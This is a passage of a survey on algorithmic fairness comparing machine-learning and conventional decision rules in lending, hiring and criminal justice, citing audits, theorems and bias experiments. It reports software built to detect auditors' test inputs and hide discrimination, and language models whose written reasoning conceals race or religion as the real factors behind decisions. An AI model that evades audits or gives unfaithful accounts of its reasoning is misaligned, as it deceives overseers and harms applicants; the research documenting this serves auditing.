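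Rudin concedes that readable models take more expertise and computing effort to build. Companies also have little reason to sell them, since a customer who has seen a three-rule list does not need to pay for it again. Rudin therefore suggests banning black-box models in certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task.

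The argument is strongest for the tabular data that lenders and courts keep. In 2018 Rudin reported not yet having found a high-stakes problem that needed a fully black-box model. This is useful evidence, but it comes from one researcher's projects. Software that analyzes application letters or interviews does not start with a short list of meaningful columns, and Rudin accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images.

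Rudin's argument counts against complex and secret rules in both conventional and AI-based software. It applies to COMPAS, which experts designed, but not to the CORELS list, which a computer learned.

### Testing a model by running it

In *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) accept that nobody can work out what a complex model will do by reading its code. They argue that discrimination may still be easier to prove in a model than in a person, because an investigator can run the model.

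A manager accused of rejecting women may lie about what influenced the decision, or may not know. Kleinberg and colleagues cite eye-tracking research in which hiring managers spent an average of six seconds on each CV. An investigator cannot erase the manager's memory and present the same CV with one detail changed. But an investigator can easily run a model again after changing only that detail, and repeat the test for a thousand applicants.

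The investigator can also examine how the model was built. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the screener, which scores each applicant, from the trainer, which builds the screener from past cases. Once people have chosen the outcome to predict, the inputs, and the training procedure, including the sample of past cases, the trainer produces the screener mechanically. Any gap between groups must then come from one of those choices or from differences that already exist outside the software.

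Suppose a hiring model recommends 50% of men and 30% of women. An investigator finds that it predicts hours worked, retrains it to predict sales per hour, and sees the women's rate rise to 42% while the men's stays the same. Adding applicants' school grades to the inputs raises the women's rate to 46%. Of the 20-point gap, 12 points came from the choice of target and 4 from missing inputs, and the other 4 are still unexplained. Retraining can also expose a model that a company deliberately built to underrate women, because an outsider who starts from the same data and target should be able to build a noticeably more accurate one.

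Rerunning a model with a different entry for race won't change the result if the model uses only proxies for race, so the investigator must vary the suspected proxies or compare results across real groups.

The larger difficulty is that Kleinberg and colleagues compare models with people, not with conventional software. Someone can run a hand-written program on altered inputs just as easily as a model, and can also read it. The reply from Kleinberg and colleagues answers an employer who trusts a recruiter's instinct more than a model, but it does not show that a model is easier to audit than a checklist.

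The reasons behind a model's rules may be easier to trace than those behind a checklist's. A model's developer has to specify a target and assemble a data set, and both can be kept. A checklist's requirement of three years' credit history may rest on evidence, a guess or prejudice, and the person who chose it may have retired long ago. Finding out why the requirement exists can be as hard as finding out why a manager turned someone down.

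Even this advantage depends on good records. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require developers to store every component, including the training data, and make it available for examination. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. They also exclude from their argument systems such as web search and online advertising, where models change so quickly that the version behind a disputed decision may no longer exist.

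### The access auditors need and the access they get

An audit is a structured test of how a system treats different groups. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, which lets them submit inputs and see the outputs. That is enough to rerun cases with altered entries. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors need more access than this. They distinguish grey-box access to some of a model's inner workings, white-box access to all of them, and "outside-the-box" access to documents such as development methods and internal tests.

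To carry out the investigation that Kleinberg and colleagues describe, an auditor needs black-box access, the training data, the target and the development records. To compare groups, the auditor also needs real applicants' records that include each person's group.

Barcomb, Licorish and colleagues (2026), in *How Fair is Software Fairness Testing?*, point out that opacity makes it hard to see when two biases cancel each other out. A lender's model might subtract 10 points for living in a certain district and add 10 for holding a credit-union account, with no good reason for either. If half of group B lives in the district and half has such an account, the group's average score doesn't change, and someone comparing only average scores would find nothing wrong. But members of group B who live in the district and have no account still lose 10 points. Anyone reading a written scorecard would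 see both rules.

In 2025 and 2026, independent auditors mostly lacked the access they needed. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) reports that successful outside audits are relatively few and that the audited organisation largely sets the terms on which it shares data. The EU has begun to require audits under its Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act, but these rules mainly cover online platforms, not the software that public services use to make decisions. Data-protection authorities may have the legal power to audit such software but often lack the resources. *Access Denied* also cites corporate pressure that stopped AlgorithmWatch from studying Instagram's algorithms. A year later, Barcomb and colleagues report that most AI systems are not transparent to anyone outside the company that develops them, so most research on fairness testing relies on inputs and outputs.

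Partial access can lead auditors to wrong answers. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other health-care coverage. They gave the auditor either summary statistics, individual records with the model's outputs, or individual records without them. The auditor had to estimate how differently the model treated two groups, which is among the simplest tasks in auditing. Common privacy measures, such as sharing less data or anonymising it, could greatly increase the errors in estimates from individual records.

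A company can call itself transparent while sharing too few records to reveal much about whether its software is fair. In the loan example from the first section, the software refused 36% of good payers in group B and 12% in group A, a gap of 24 percentage points. If an auditor receives the records of only 20 good payers from group B, the margin of error around the 36% is about 21 points, nearly as large as the gap.

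Zaccour and colleagues also blame poor access for much of the dispute over ProPublica's study of COMPAS. Better access would have settled whether the formula used race, but not whether to judge the scores by their calibration or their error rates.

Owners of conventional software can refuse access in the same ways. If an owner cooperates, however, an auditor may need only the document and a few hours to check a written rule, while checking a complex model takes data, computing power and well-designed tests. The extra work needed to find unfairness is a real disadvantage of complex models, but neither Rudin nor Kleinberg and colleagues measured whether unfair models stay in use longer than unfair written rules.

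### How a simple rule can hurt the weaker group

*Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) uses a mathematical model to challenge the idea that rules are fairer if they are easier to read and check. In the model, applicants belong to an advantaged group A or a disadvantaged group D. Each has a set of features x and a true value f(x), such as future job performance. The value depends only on the features, so two people with the same features are equally good candidates regardless of group.

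Group D's disadvantage is that fewer of its members have the features that lead to high values. If μ(x, A) is the share of all applicants who have features x and belong to A, then for any two sets of features with f(x) > f(x′):

μ(x, A) / μ(x, D) > μ(x′, A) / μ(x′, D)

In words, the ratio of A's members to D's rises with every step up in value.

A simple rule sorts applicants into cells by some of their features and ignores the rest. For example, one cell might contain everyone with a degree and less than five years' experience. Each applicant's score is the average value of their cell, and the rule fills the available places from the highest-scoring cell down. Short decision trees and rules that use only a few variables work this way. Kleinberg and Mullainathan judge a rule by its efficiency, which is the average true value of the people it admits, and its equity, which is group D's share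 of the places.

They prove two theorems. The first is that every simple rule has an alternative that does at least as well on both measures for any number of places and strictly better on both for some number. The second is that if a simple rule ignores group membership and puts people of different value in the same cell, adding group membership makes it more accurate and reduces D's share. Group membership would add no accuracy to a rule that used the full set of features.

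One of their illustrations is a college that stops reading admissions essays. Suppose 100 people from each group apply, and only their essays distinguish them. Group A has 60 strong applicants and group D has 30, each with a value of 10. The other 110 applicants are weak, with a value of 4. If the college ignores the essays, all applicants fall into a single cell and get its average as their score, which is (90 × 10 + 110 × 4) / 200 = 6.7. The table shows the expected results if the college breaks ties at random.

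| Rule | 30 places: average value | 30 places: D's share | 90 places: average value | 90 places: D's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore strength, everyone scores 6.7 | 6.7 | 50% | 6.7 | 50% |
| Use group only, A scores 7.6 and D 5.8 | 7.6 | 0% | 7.6 | 0% |
| D's strong applicants first, then everyone else | 10 | 100% | 7.4 | 61% |
| Rank by true value | 10 | 33% | 10 | 33% |

The second row illustrates the second theorem. Without the essays, group membership helps predict how good an applicant's essay would have been. A college that cares only about accuracy now has a reason to prefer applicants from A, and D's 30 strong applicants cannot show that they are strong. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to a field experiment by Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr on laws that stop employers from asking about criminal records. Racial gaps in callbacks grew after such laws took effect, perhaps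 because employers used race to guess whether applicants had a record.

In an extreme case, group membership can be more useful than any real qualification. Suppose a job needs at least two of three skills, and each skill is present in 90% of A's members and 10% of D's, independently of the others. An employer who can check only one skill and hires from those who have it gets a suitable person 91% of the time, compared with 97% for an employer who checks no skills and hires only from A.

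The third row of the table illustrates the first theorem. Moving D's strong applicants to the top improves on the simple rule in both average value and D's share for any number of places below 200. The general proof is similar. In a cell that contains both groups, Kleinberg and Mullainathan move a few of D's best members up or a few of A's worst members down. Either change raises the average value of those admitted early and D's share of them.

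The proof is harder when the rule already puts the two groups in separate cells. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that some member of A must then score higher than a member of D with the same features. In the table's second row, a strong applicant from A scores 7.6 and an equally strong one from D scores 5.8. Removing that difference by moving D's applicant up, A's down, or both to a shared position again improves both measures. The second theorem follows more directly. Under the disadvantage condition, A's members have a higher average value than D's in any cell that mixes people of different value, so splitting the cell by group moves A up and D down.

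The first theorem guarantees that some more complex rule is better on both counts, but the most accurate rule may not be. Ranking by true value gives D about a third of 30 places, compared with half under the simple rule. The college could raise D's share of the 30 places by choosing its members first among equally strong applicants. With 90 places, all the strong applicants get in, and D's share is a third however the college breaks ties. A bank that replaces a short checklist with the most accurate model it can build may therefore lend to fewer members of the disadvantaged group.

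The better rule in the third row also uses group membership, in D's favour. In this example, no rule that ignores the group can beat the simple rule on both measures, because admitting a larger proportion of strong applicants always means admitting relatively more applicants from A. Kleinberg and Mullainathan reply that the groups need not be legally protected ones. They could be regions or types of school, which colleges often take into account. Where the groups are races or sexes and the law forbids using them, the improvement may not be achievable in practice.

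The disadvantage condition also requires more than a higher average value for A than for D. Kleinberg and Mullainathan construct a case in which A's overall average is slightly higher (0.182 against 0.174), but D's is higher both among people with a certain feature and among people without it. A simple rule that uses this feature and the group then favours D, and no other rule improves on it in both efficiency and equity.

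These results conflict with Rudin's less than they seem to. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a better rule exists but not that it is much better, and it may treat only a tiny fraction of applicants differently. If the ignored features hardly matter, a readable model can be almost as accurate as a complex one, as Rudin found. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also assume that the true values are known. If the labels reflect prejudice, a more complex model may just reproduce it more exactly.

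Hand-written rules are usually simple in this sense, since few people would write a checklist with 200 conditions, so conventional software can have the drawback that the theorems describe. Much machine learning can have it too. Training methods often limit a decision tree's growth or drop weak variables, because a simpler model tends to predict new cases better. The theorems do not cover linear models, such as point scores and logistic regressions, because these do not sort people into cells. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave them as an open question.

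## Controlled experiments on trained models

Researchers can test predictions that follow from the arguments about training data and opacity. In a controlled experiment, they change one thing, such as the size of a model or the name on a CV, keep everything else the same and measure the effect on the results.

### Amplification in photographs

In the best-known early experiment on bias amplification, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (*Men Also Like Shopping*, 2017) trained a model on photographs of everyday activities to name both the activity and the person doing it. In the training data, 33% of the people cooking were men. In new photographs, the model labelled only 16% of the people cooking as men, so the gap between women and men doubled from about 34 percentage points to 68.

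Cooking was an extreme case. The average amplification across 212 activities was 5 points, and fewer than half of the activities showed any. The average rose to 7.2 points for activities in which more than 70% of the people in the training data were of one sex. Zhao and colleagues then added a constraint that kept each activity's share of men and women close to its share in the training data. This cut amplification by about 40% with almost no loss of accuracy.

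Wang and Russakovsky later found faults in the measure behind these figures. It classed an object as male if more than half of the people pictured with it were men. In the second data set that Zhao and colleagues used, 71% of the people were men, but only 56% of those pictured with ovens were. Ovens therefore appeared with women more often than expected by chance, yet the measure classed them as male. When the model exaggerated the link between women and ovens, the measure showed a decrease in bias.

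The measure also combined errors in predicting a person's sex with errors in predicting the object pictured. Men made up 70% of the people pictured with keyboards in the data and 83% in the predictions. The model predicted keyboards in men's pictures less often than they occurred, but it labeled too many of the people at keyboards as men. Lending and hiring software predicts repayment or performance, not the applicant's sex, so the relevant error there is a person's group influencing the prediction. Wang and Russakovsky measured that error separately on ordinary photographs and got 0.0009, with a margin of error of 0.0017, which is indistinguishable from zero.

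In this second data set, the model had labelled 75.6% of people as men when 71.2% were. The better cut-off corrected this simple error and removed nearly all the amplification. The 2017 study is good evidence that a model can exaggerate a stereotype when it labels people, but much weaker evidence that it will exaggerate disparities when it makes decisions about them.

### Small models and large ones

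Nobody controls how closely sex and activity are linked in photographs from the web, so they are poorly suited to finding the cause of amplification. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) set the strength of the link themselves. They randomly labelled half of the categories in standard collections of small pictures as positive and the other half as negative, and trained neural networks to tell the two apart. They also created two artificial groups by inverting some of the pictures, as in a photographic negative. Inversion is unrelated to what a picture shows, so any link between group and label came from the researchers.

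They inverted each positive picture with probability ½ − ε and each negative one with probability ½ + ε. If ε is 0.3, about 20% of positive pictures and 80% of negative ones are inverted. A model that classified pictures only by whether they were inverted would be right 80% of the time and have a BiasAmp of 0.2.

The researchers averaged their results over 20 random divisions of the categories so that no single odd division could decide the outcome. The models consistently amplified the bias when ε was between 0 and ½. At ε = 0 there was no bias to amplify, and at ε = ½ the bias was already at its maximum.

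Hall and colleagues then varied the models' flexibility, which they call capacity. They changed the number of layers from 8 to 110, the width of the layers from 4 to 64 channels, and the strength of the penalty on large weights. In all three experiments, bias amplification was lowest at a medium capacity and rose in both directions. Models with too little capacity could amplify bias more than those with too much.

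The researchers suggest a different reason for each arm of the V. A small network recognises the objects poorly, so it relies on the easiest available signal, which is whether the picture is inverted. A large network can recognise the objects but has spare capacity, so it also uses inversion, which makes its predictions more confident.

Their other experiments support the explanation for small networks. The networks amplified bias most early in training, before they had learned much about the objects. They quickly became accurate on pictures that fitted the pattern but improved slowly on the exceptions. When the researchers swapped the tasks, so that networks had to predict inversion and the object determined the group, the networks reduced the bias early in training. The researchers also blended two pictures, one that determined the label and one that determined the group. The networks reduced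 the bias when the group picture was faint and amplified it when the group picture was much clearer than the label picture.

The smallest networks did not amplify bias least, so complexity alone does not explain the amplification. It depended on whether a network could do the task without relying on group membership. More training data did not always help. Amplification was highest with a moderate amount of data and lower with very little, probably because the networks then failed to learn even the biased pattern. The theory by Subramonian and colleagues, in which very small models barely widen the gap between groups, concerns differences in error rates, so it does not contradict the result for the smallest networks.

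Developers have some control over the problem, but tuning a model for accuracy alone may not solve it. The penalty that minimised amplification was nearly three times as strong as the one that gave the best accuracy.

In lending, a person's group may well be easier to recognise than the outcome. Cheng and colleagues could identify race from names and neighbourhoods with high accuracy, whereas nobody can predict default that well from an application form. A lender's small model could therefore amplify bias for the same reason the small networks did. However, the experiment covered only yes-or-no decisions about pictures, with two groups. Even its smallest network was far more complicated than a scorecard, so the results for small networks do not show how a short written rule would behave.

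### Labels that describe and labels that judge

The wording of the question put to data labelers can also make a model harsher. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, invented four codes of conduct: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet policy for an apartment building and rules for an online forum. Each code banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. The researchers paid online workers to label 2,000 pictures or comments for each code.

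Some workers recorded whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the code. The researchers then applied a written rule that an item broke the code if the worker had ticked any feature. Other workers read the code and judged directly whether the item broke it. Twenty workers labelled each item under each method.

Describing the features led to more violations under all four codes, although the two methods should have agreed because the codes banned only those features. The average difference was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 for meals and pets. Giving the describers some context, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, did not remove the difference.

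Workers who judged an item tended to give it the benefit of the doubt. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest they did so because a wrong judgement could harm someone, while a wrong description is only a factual mistake. A rule that treats any ticked feature as a violation can also enlarge small differences between describing and judging. Suppose workers tick each of three unrelated features 20% of the time when describing an item but would tick each only 15% of the time when judging it. The chance of at least one tick is then 49% when describing and 39% when judging, so a 5-point difference becomes a 10-point difference.

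The difference carried over to models trained on the two sets of labels. When tested against human judgements of new items, the models trained on labels based on descriptions were less accurate and wrongly reported more violations. The loss of accuracy was as large as if the researchers had added errors to 20–40% of the training labels or discarded at least half of the data.

A model can be harsher without being unfair to a particular group. In a preliminary check on the forum comments, the gap in violation rates between the two kinds of model was only slightly larger for comments that mentioned women (14.6 points) than for comments that mentioned men (13.5 points).

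The experiment also points to a problem with written rules, because one had made the labels too harsh before anyone trained a model on them. A conventional program that applied the same rule to a clerk's descriptions would have reported the same violations. The models trained on direct judgements did better because they learned some of the workers' leniency, which nobody had written into the codes. They would also have learned any tendency the workers had to be more lenient towards some people than others.

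### Paired tests of language models

Most of the recent experiments test large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers first train these models to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, then train them further to follow instructions and behave acceptably, a stage called post-training or alignment. An employer can give such a model a job description and a CV and ask whether to interview the candidate. To test the model for bias, researchers submit the same CV twice, changing only the candidate's apparent race or sex, and compare the answers.

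In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models 111 real CVs from the information technology sector, changing the names to vary the candidates' apparent race and gender. All the prompts told the models not to discriminate. When the prompts contained little beyond the CV and the instructions, the models treated the groups almost equally. When the researchers added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page, gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates. The racial gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open model, rose from 2 points to 11.

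Small changes to the prompt had a large effect on racial gaps in the models' decisions. When the prompt included details about the technology company Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points if they had to answer only yes or no. The gap vanished when the models wrote out their reasoning first, and returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused the gaps, but removing that language left them about as large. An employer who tests a model with one prompt therefore learns little about how it will behave with another.

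Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, ran a much larger experiment covering 29 models and 177 occupations. They generated CVs from US labour-market data, added a statement of each candidate's sex, race and disability status, and asked each model to make 70,800 choices between two candidates. The candidates in each pair also differed in qualifications, so the researchers used a regression to separate the effect of each characteristic.

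Among the 20 post-trained models, women were 13% more likely to be chosen than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates were 8% more likely to be chosen than white candidates. Disabled candidates were 6% less likely to be chosen than non-disabled candidates. Given a man and a woman with equal qualifications, the models would choose the woman about 53 times in 100. That is an impact ratio of 0.89 for men, above the 0.8 threshold below which a ratio indicates adverse impact.

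Post-training appears to be the main source of these effects. In ten models tested before and after post-training, the advantages for women and Black candidates were about five times as large afterwards, and the penalty for disability was about two and a half times as large. However, before post-training the models also barely responded to qualifications, and their choices were close to random. Post-training made the weights on qualifications roughly three to five times as large, so the disability penalty shrank relative to those weights.

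Wang and colleagues looked for the cause of the penalty in the post-training data of Olmo 3, a family of models whose training data is public. In the safety portion of that data, about as many examples mentioned disability as race or sex. But examples that argued for equal treatment were 34% less common for disability than for sex and 40% less common than for race. This shortage is a plausible explanation for the penalty, but the researchers did not test it by changing the data and retraining a model.

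### Why the studies disagree about who benefits

Some experiments have found the opposite racial bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Wilson and Caliskan in which software favoured white-associated names in 85% of comparisons and disadvantaged Black men most. That figure measures how often white-associated names were favoured, not by how much, so it is not comparable to a 12-point gap in interview rates.

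The software also worked differently. It used embeddings, which turn each text into a list of numbers, and ranked CVs by how close their numbers were to those of the job description. Post-training teaches a chatbot how to respond to questions about people, which may affect its answer when it is asked whom to hire. That training is less relevant to a system that only measures similarity, which is more likely to reproduce associations from ordinary text.

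Whether a request states a person's group or only hints at it also matters. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on yes-or-no requests in English and Dutch. When the text stated people's characteristics, both models favoured younger people, women and people with an African-American background. In GPT-3.5's Dutch answers, changing "male" to "female" made a yes 10.6% more likely on average in cases that were not already clear-cut. When the text only hinted at the person's sex, the effect was usually no longer statistically significant. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models made covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect, an even subtler signal.

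In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used several signals in the same experiment, including names, pronouns and explicit labels. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, on 1,336 pairings of a CV with a job description. They reported hiring effects that favoured women and Black candidates by about 3 to 5 percentage points.

| Study | Software tested | Signal | Favoured | Reported effect |
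|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks | Commercial and open chat models | Names, colleges | Black and female candidates | Up to 12 points |
| Wang and colleagues | 20 models after post-training | Stated outright | Women, Black and non-disabled candidates | 13%, 8% and 6% |
| Arcuschin and colleagues | 7 chat models | Names, pronouns, labels | Black and female candidates | About 3 to 5 points |
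| *Discrimination by LLMs* | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o | Stated outright | Younger, female and African-American people | Up to 10.6% for sex |
| Wilson and Caliskan | Embedding models | Names | White-associated names | Ahead in 85% of comparisons |

The direction of the gap is fairly consistent among chat models when a name or statement indicates the candidate's race or sex. The same may not hold for other software, other signals or other groups, as the results for disability show. Most of the tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and a change in post-training could change the outcome. A gap in favour of a historically disadvantaged group is still a disparity, since the software gives different answers for people with the same CV.

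### Accents, voices and faces

Some models now accept speech, so they can respond to how people sound as well as to what they say. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compared answers to questions spoken in different accents. Accent had no significant overall effect across 2,880 helpfulness scores on a scale from 1 to 5. But when the researchers had to choose between two answers, answers to speakers with an Eastern European accent won only 31.6% of the time and lost to those for every other accent.

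The two results are compatible. So many answers scored 3 that the scale could hide small differences that a forced choice brings out. Pooling the models also hid differences between them. The average scores for the best- and worst-served accents were 0.59 points apart for LFM2-Audio but only 0.14 points apart for Qwen3-Omni. The answers remained polite to everyone, with 88% of the comparisons of respectfulness ending in a tie, so users who received worse advice would have had no rudeness to alert them.

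Accent seems to matter more in some tasks than in others. *VIBE* (2026) found the largest differences when models gave advice (an average bias score of 8.25) and the smallest when they reviewed job candidates (1.97). These scores are based on recordings of only 24 speakers, but the models ranked in much the same order on a second collection of recordings (a correlation of 0.76), so the differences between models are unlikely to be due to the choice of recordings.

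A speaker's appearance can also affect how a model rates their speech. *Visual Interference in Speech Evaluation* (2026) paired identical recordings of native speakers with different faces. In English, most of the commercial models wrongly reported a foreign accent when the face was Asian. In Korean, the same models rated speakers as more competent whatever face was shown, and the increase was largest for white and Black faces. A finding about accent or race in one language may therefore not hold in another.

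### Whether an explanation reveals the bias

Opacity would matter less if a model came with a reliable account of its decisions. Some tools try to explain decisions from outside the model by changing an applicant's details many times and recording which changes affect the output. Many of the altered records are unlike any real applicant, for example a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how a dishonest developer can exploit this to hide discrimination from two popular tools, LIME and SHAP. The developer's software detects the artificial records and gives them harmless answers, while still discriminating against real people.

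Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer. Karvonen and Marks checked whether this reasoning revealed the racial and gender gaps they had found. They examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex. The written reasoning never mentioned race or sex as a factor. It gave neutral-sounding grounds for both decisions, even though the qualifications were identical.

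Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search for such hidden factors. One language model reads a sample of applications and suggests details that might affect decisions, such as religion or a formal writing style. The software then creates versions of each application with and without the detail and submits both to the model under test. The researchers set aside applications that get the same decision twice and compare how many of the rest succeed only with the detail and how many only without it. If the difference is too large to be chance, and the written reasoning cites the detail in no more than 30% of these cases, they count the detail as a hidden influence.

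In one test, the researchers added a sentence about religion to 2,500 invented loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a net difference of about 92 applications. The model mentioned religion in its reasoning in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. It could describe the same applicant's debt-to-income ratio as a serious problem in one version and as acceptable in the other. Using this method, the researchers also found influences they had not thought of in advance, including fluency in Spanish and the formality of an applicant's writing.

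Not every influence was hidden, though. When a combination of model and detail did not count as hidden, it was usually because the model had cited the detail too often. The evidence for some of the hidden influences is also weak, since a third had margins of error that included zero. Some of the details may be legitimate grounds for a decision, such as good English for a job that requires it. The results show that written reasoning is an unreliable check for bias, but they do not show that it is always misleading.

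Running the models on altered inputs revealed the bias in both studies, as Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues had argued it could. But an auditor who relied on the models' own explanations would have missed most of it.

Access to a model's internals can also help to remove a bias. Karvonen and Marks gave open models texts that differed in the race or sex of the person described, and averaged the models' internal numbers for each group. The difference between the averages was a direction associated with race or sex. Whenever a model read a CV, they shifted its internal numbers along that direction to the midpoint between the groups. The gaps in interview rates fell below 2.5 percentage points in every test.

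The correction also worked on CVs that signalled race through an alumni network instead of a name. The networks were at Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, and at Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly white. The models had favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, and the correction removed most of this gap. It lowered the models' scores on a standard test of general knowledge by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. An employer who rents a commercial model usually cannot make such a correction, because the developer does not give customers access to the model's internals.

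### The missing conventional program

Controlled experiments are good at isolating causes, but they rarely include a conventional program for comparison. The written rule in the labelling experiment was close to one, but the researchers used it to make training labels. In none of the experiments on language models did researchers also assess the same CVs with a hand-written checklist.

In a paired test, changing the candidate's name cannot change the score from a checklist that awards points for degrees and years of experience, because the checklist doesn't use the name. A language model processes the whole CV, and anything in it may affect the output. This disadvantage supports the claim that AI-based software is more prone to unfair outcomes. Removing the names would only partly solve the problem, as the results for colleges show.

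But paired tests miss proxies, which are a checklist's most likely fault. Suppose 100 men and 100 women are equally good at a job, but 10 of the men and 40 of the women have an employment gap. A checklist that rejects everyone with a gap interviews 90 men and 60 women, an impact ratio of 0.67, yet it passes the paired test perfectly. A language model that ignored employment gaps but favoured women might interview 70 men and 75 women. It would fail the paired test by 5 points, but its impact ratio would be 0.93.

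## Machine learning and conventional models on the same data

A more direct test is to give two kinds of model the same records and the same task, so that any difference in how they treat groups comes from the models. Researchers have made such comparisons for mortgages, consumer credit, tax audits and predictions of reoffending. The conventional model is usually logistic regression or another simple statistical method, which also learns from data, so most of these studies test the effect of greater flexibility. Only the comparison with the COMPAS score includes a formula that people designed.

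### Who gains from a better mortgage model

In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) used records of US mortgages to predict which borrowers would default. Their conventional model was a logistic regression. Their main machine-learning model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the records. Both models used ordinary lending data, such as income, credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the home, but not race.

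The researchers then compared each borrower's predicted risk under the random forest and the logit. In a VoxEU column about an earlier version of the study, which covered about 10 million loans made between 2009 and 2013, they reported that the random forest predicted lower risk than the logit for about 65% of white non-Hispanic and Asian borrowers and about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers. The Stone Centre's *Predictably unequal?*, a summary of the published article, repeats both figures.

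These percentages include every borrower whose estimated risk fell, however slightly. The new model rated most white and Asian borrowers as less risky, while about as many Black and Hispanic borrowers moved up in risk as moved down. A lender that switched to the new model would therefore widen the difference between the groups.

Fuster and colleagues considered two explanations. The random forest might infer race from a combination of permitted variables and then use it to predict default, an elaborate form of the proxy problem that they call triangulation. Or it might simply be better at finding how the permitted variables relate to default, and the combinations that indicate high risk might be more common among Black and Hispanic borrowers.

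To see how the second explanation can work, suppose there are two warning signs, a large loan relative to the home's value and a recently opened credit file. Borrowers are split equally among those with neither sign, only the first, only the second, and both. Borrowers with only one sign default no more often than those with neither, but borrowers with both default four times as often.

| Borrower has | True default rate | Logit's prediction | Flexible model's prediction |
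|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sign | 4% | 2.2% | 4% |
| Exactly one sign | 4% | 5.8% | 4% |
| Both signs | 16% | 14.2% | 16% |

The logit has one weight for each sign, so it cannot represent a risk that depends only on their combination. Its best fit overrates the risk of borrowers with exactly one sign and underrates everyone else's. A flexible model gets all the rates right. Switching to it leaves the average prediction at 7%, but lowers the predicted risk of borrowers with exactly one sign and raises everyone else's. If 60% of group A and 40% of group B have exactly one sign, those shares of each group gain from the change. This happens even though the model is not given group membership and borrowers with the same signs default equally often in both groups.

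### Separating flexibility from the recovery of race

To find out which explanation fitted the mortgage data, Fuster and colleagues moved from the logit to a random forest in two steps. They first added the borrower's race to the logit, which showed how much accuracy a simple model could gain from that information. They then replaced this logit with a random forest that also included race. Because both models had race as an input, the random forest could not gain accuracy over the logit by inferring it.

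The first step produced less than 10% of the improvement on each of three measures of accuracy. It would have produced most of the improvement if the random forest had owed its advantage mainly to triangulation. According to the VoxEU column, reversing the order of the steps changes the exact share but not the conclusion. Accuracy only indirectly explains who gains and who loses, but in their published article Fuster and colleagues also traced the changes in interest rates and attributed those mainly to flexibility too.

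Searching the model for hidden proxies for race would therefore do little to help a regulator prevent the wider gap. The result might differ for a lender whose data reveal race more readily, for example through names and neighbourhoods.

People can also disagree about whether a gap that comes from better predictions is unfair. In the example, the logit had been undercharging borrowers with both signs and overcharging those with one. A bank would call the change a correction. Someone who thinks past discrimination explains why group B has more borrowers with both signs could reply that the more accurate model charges those borrowers more for the effects of that discrimination.

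### More approvals, more unequal interest rates

A change in predicted risk matters to borrowers only if it changes what lenders offer them. Fuster and colleagues built a simple model of a competitive mortgage market, in which lenders use the predictions to decide whom to approve and what interest to charge. Replacing the logit with machine learning increased the differences in interest rates between and within racial groups. But according to the Stone Centre summary, it also helped disadvantaged groups get mortgages.

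Both effects can come from sorting borrowers more finely. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a predicted default risk above 15%. The logit gives 100 applicants from group B a risk of 18% each, so the lender refuses them all. A more flexible model separates them into 60 with a risk of 10% and 40 with a risk of 30%. The lender now approves the 60, though at a high interest rate. In group A, the logit gives 100 applicants a risk of 5% each, and the flexible model separates them into 60 with a risk of 3% and 40 with a risk of 8%. All of them still get loans, but most now pay less. The gap in approval rates has shrunk from 100 percentage points to 40, while borrowers who used to pay the same interest rate now pay different ones.

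Machine learning was fairer than the logit when judged by approvals, but less fair when judged by interest rates. The approval result is less certain because the data cover only loans that lenders had already made, and the researchers could not observe how refused applicants would have behaved.

### Why flexible models leave the accuracy gap in place

A lender can also disadvantage a group by predicting less accurately whether its members will repay, so that more of its reliable borrowers look like bad risks. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, examined whether more advanced models fix this. They used credit reports on 50 million Americans from the credit bureau TransUnion, linked to data on their addresses, incomes and mortgages. To include refused applicants, they checked whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on another debt, such as a credit card or car loan,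 in the two years after applying.

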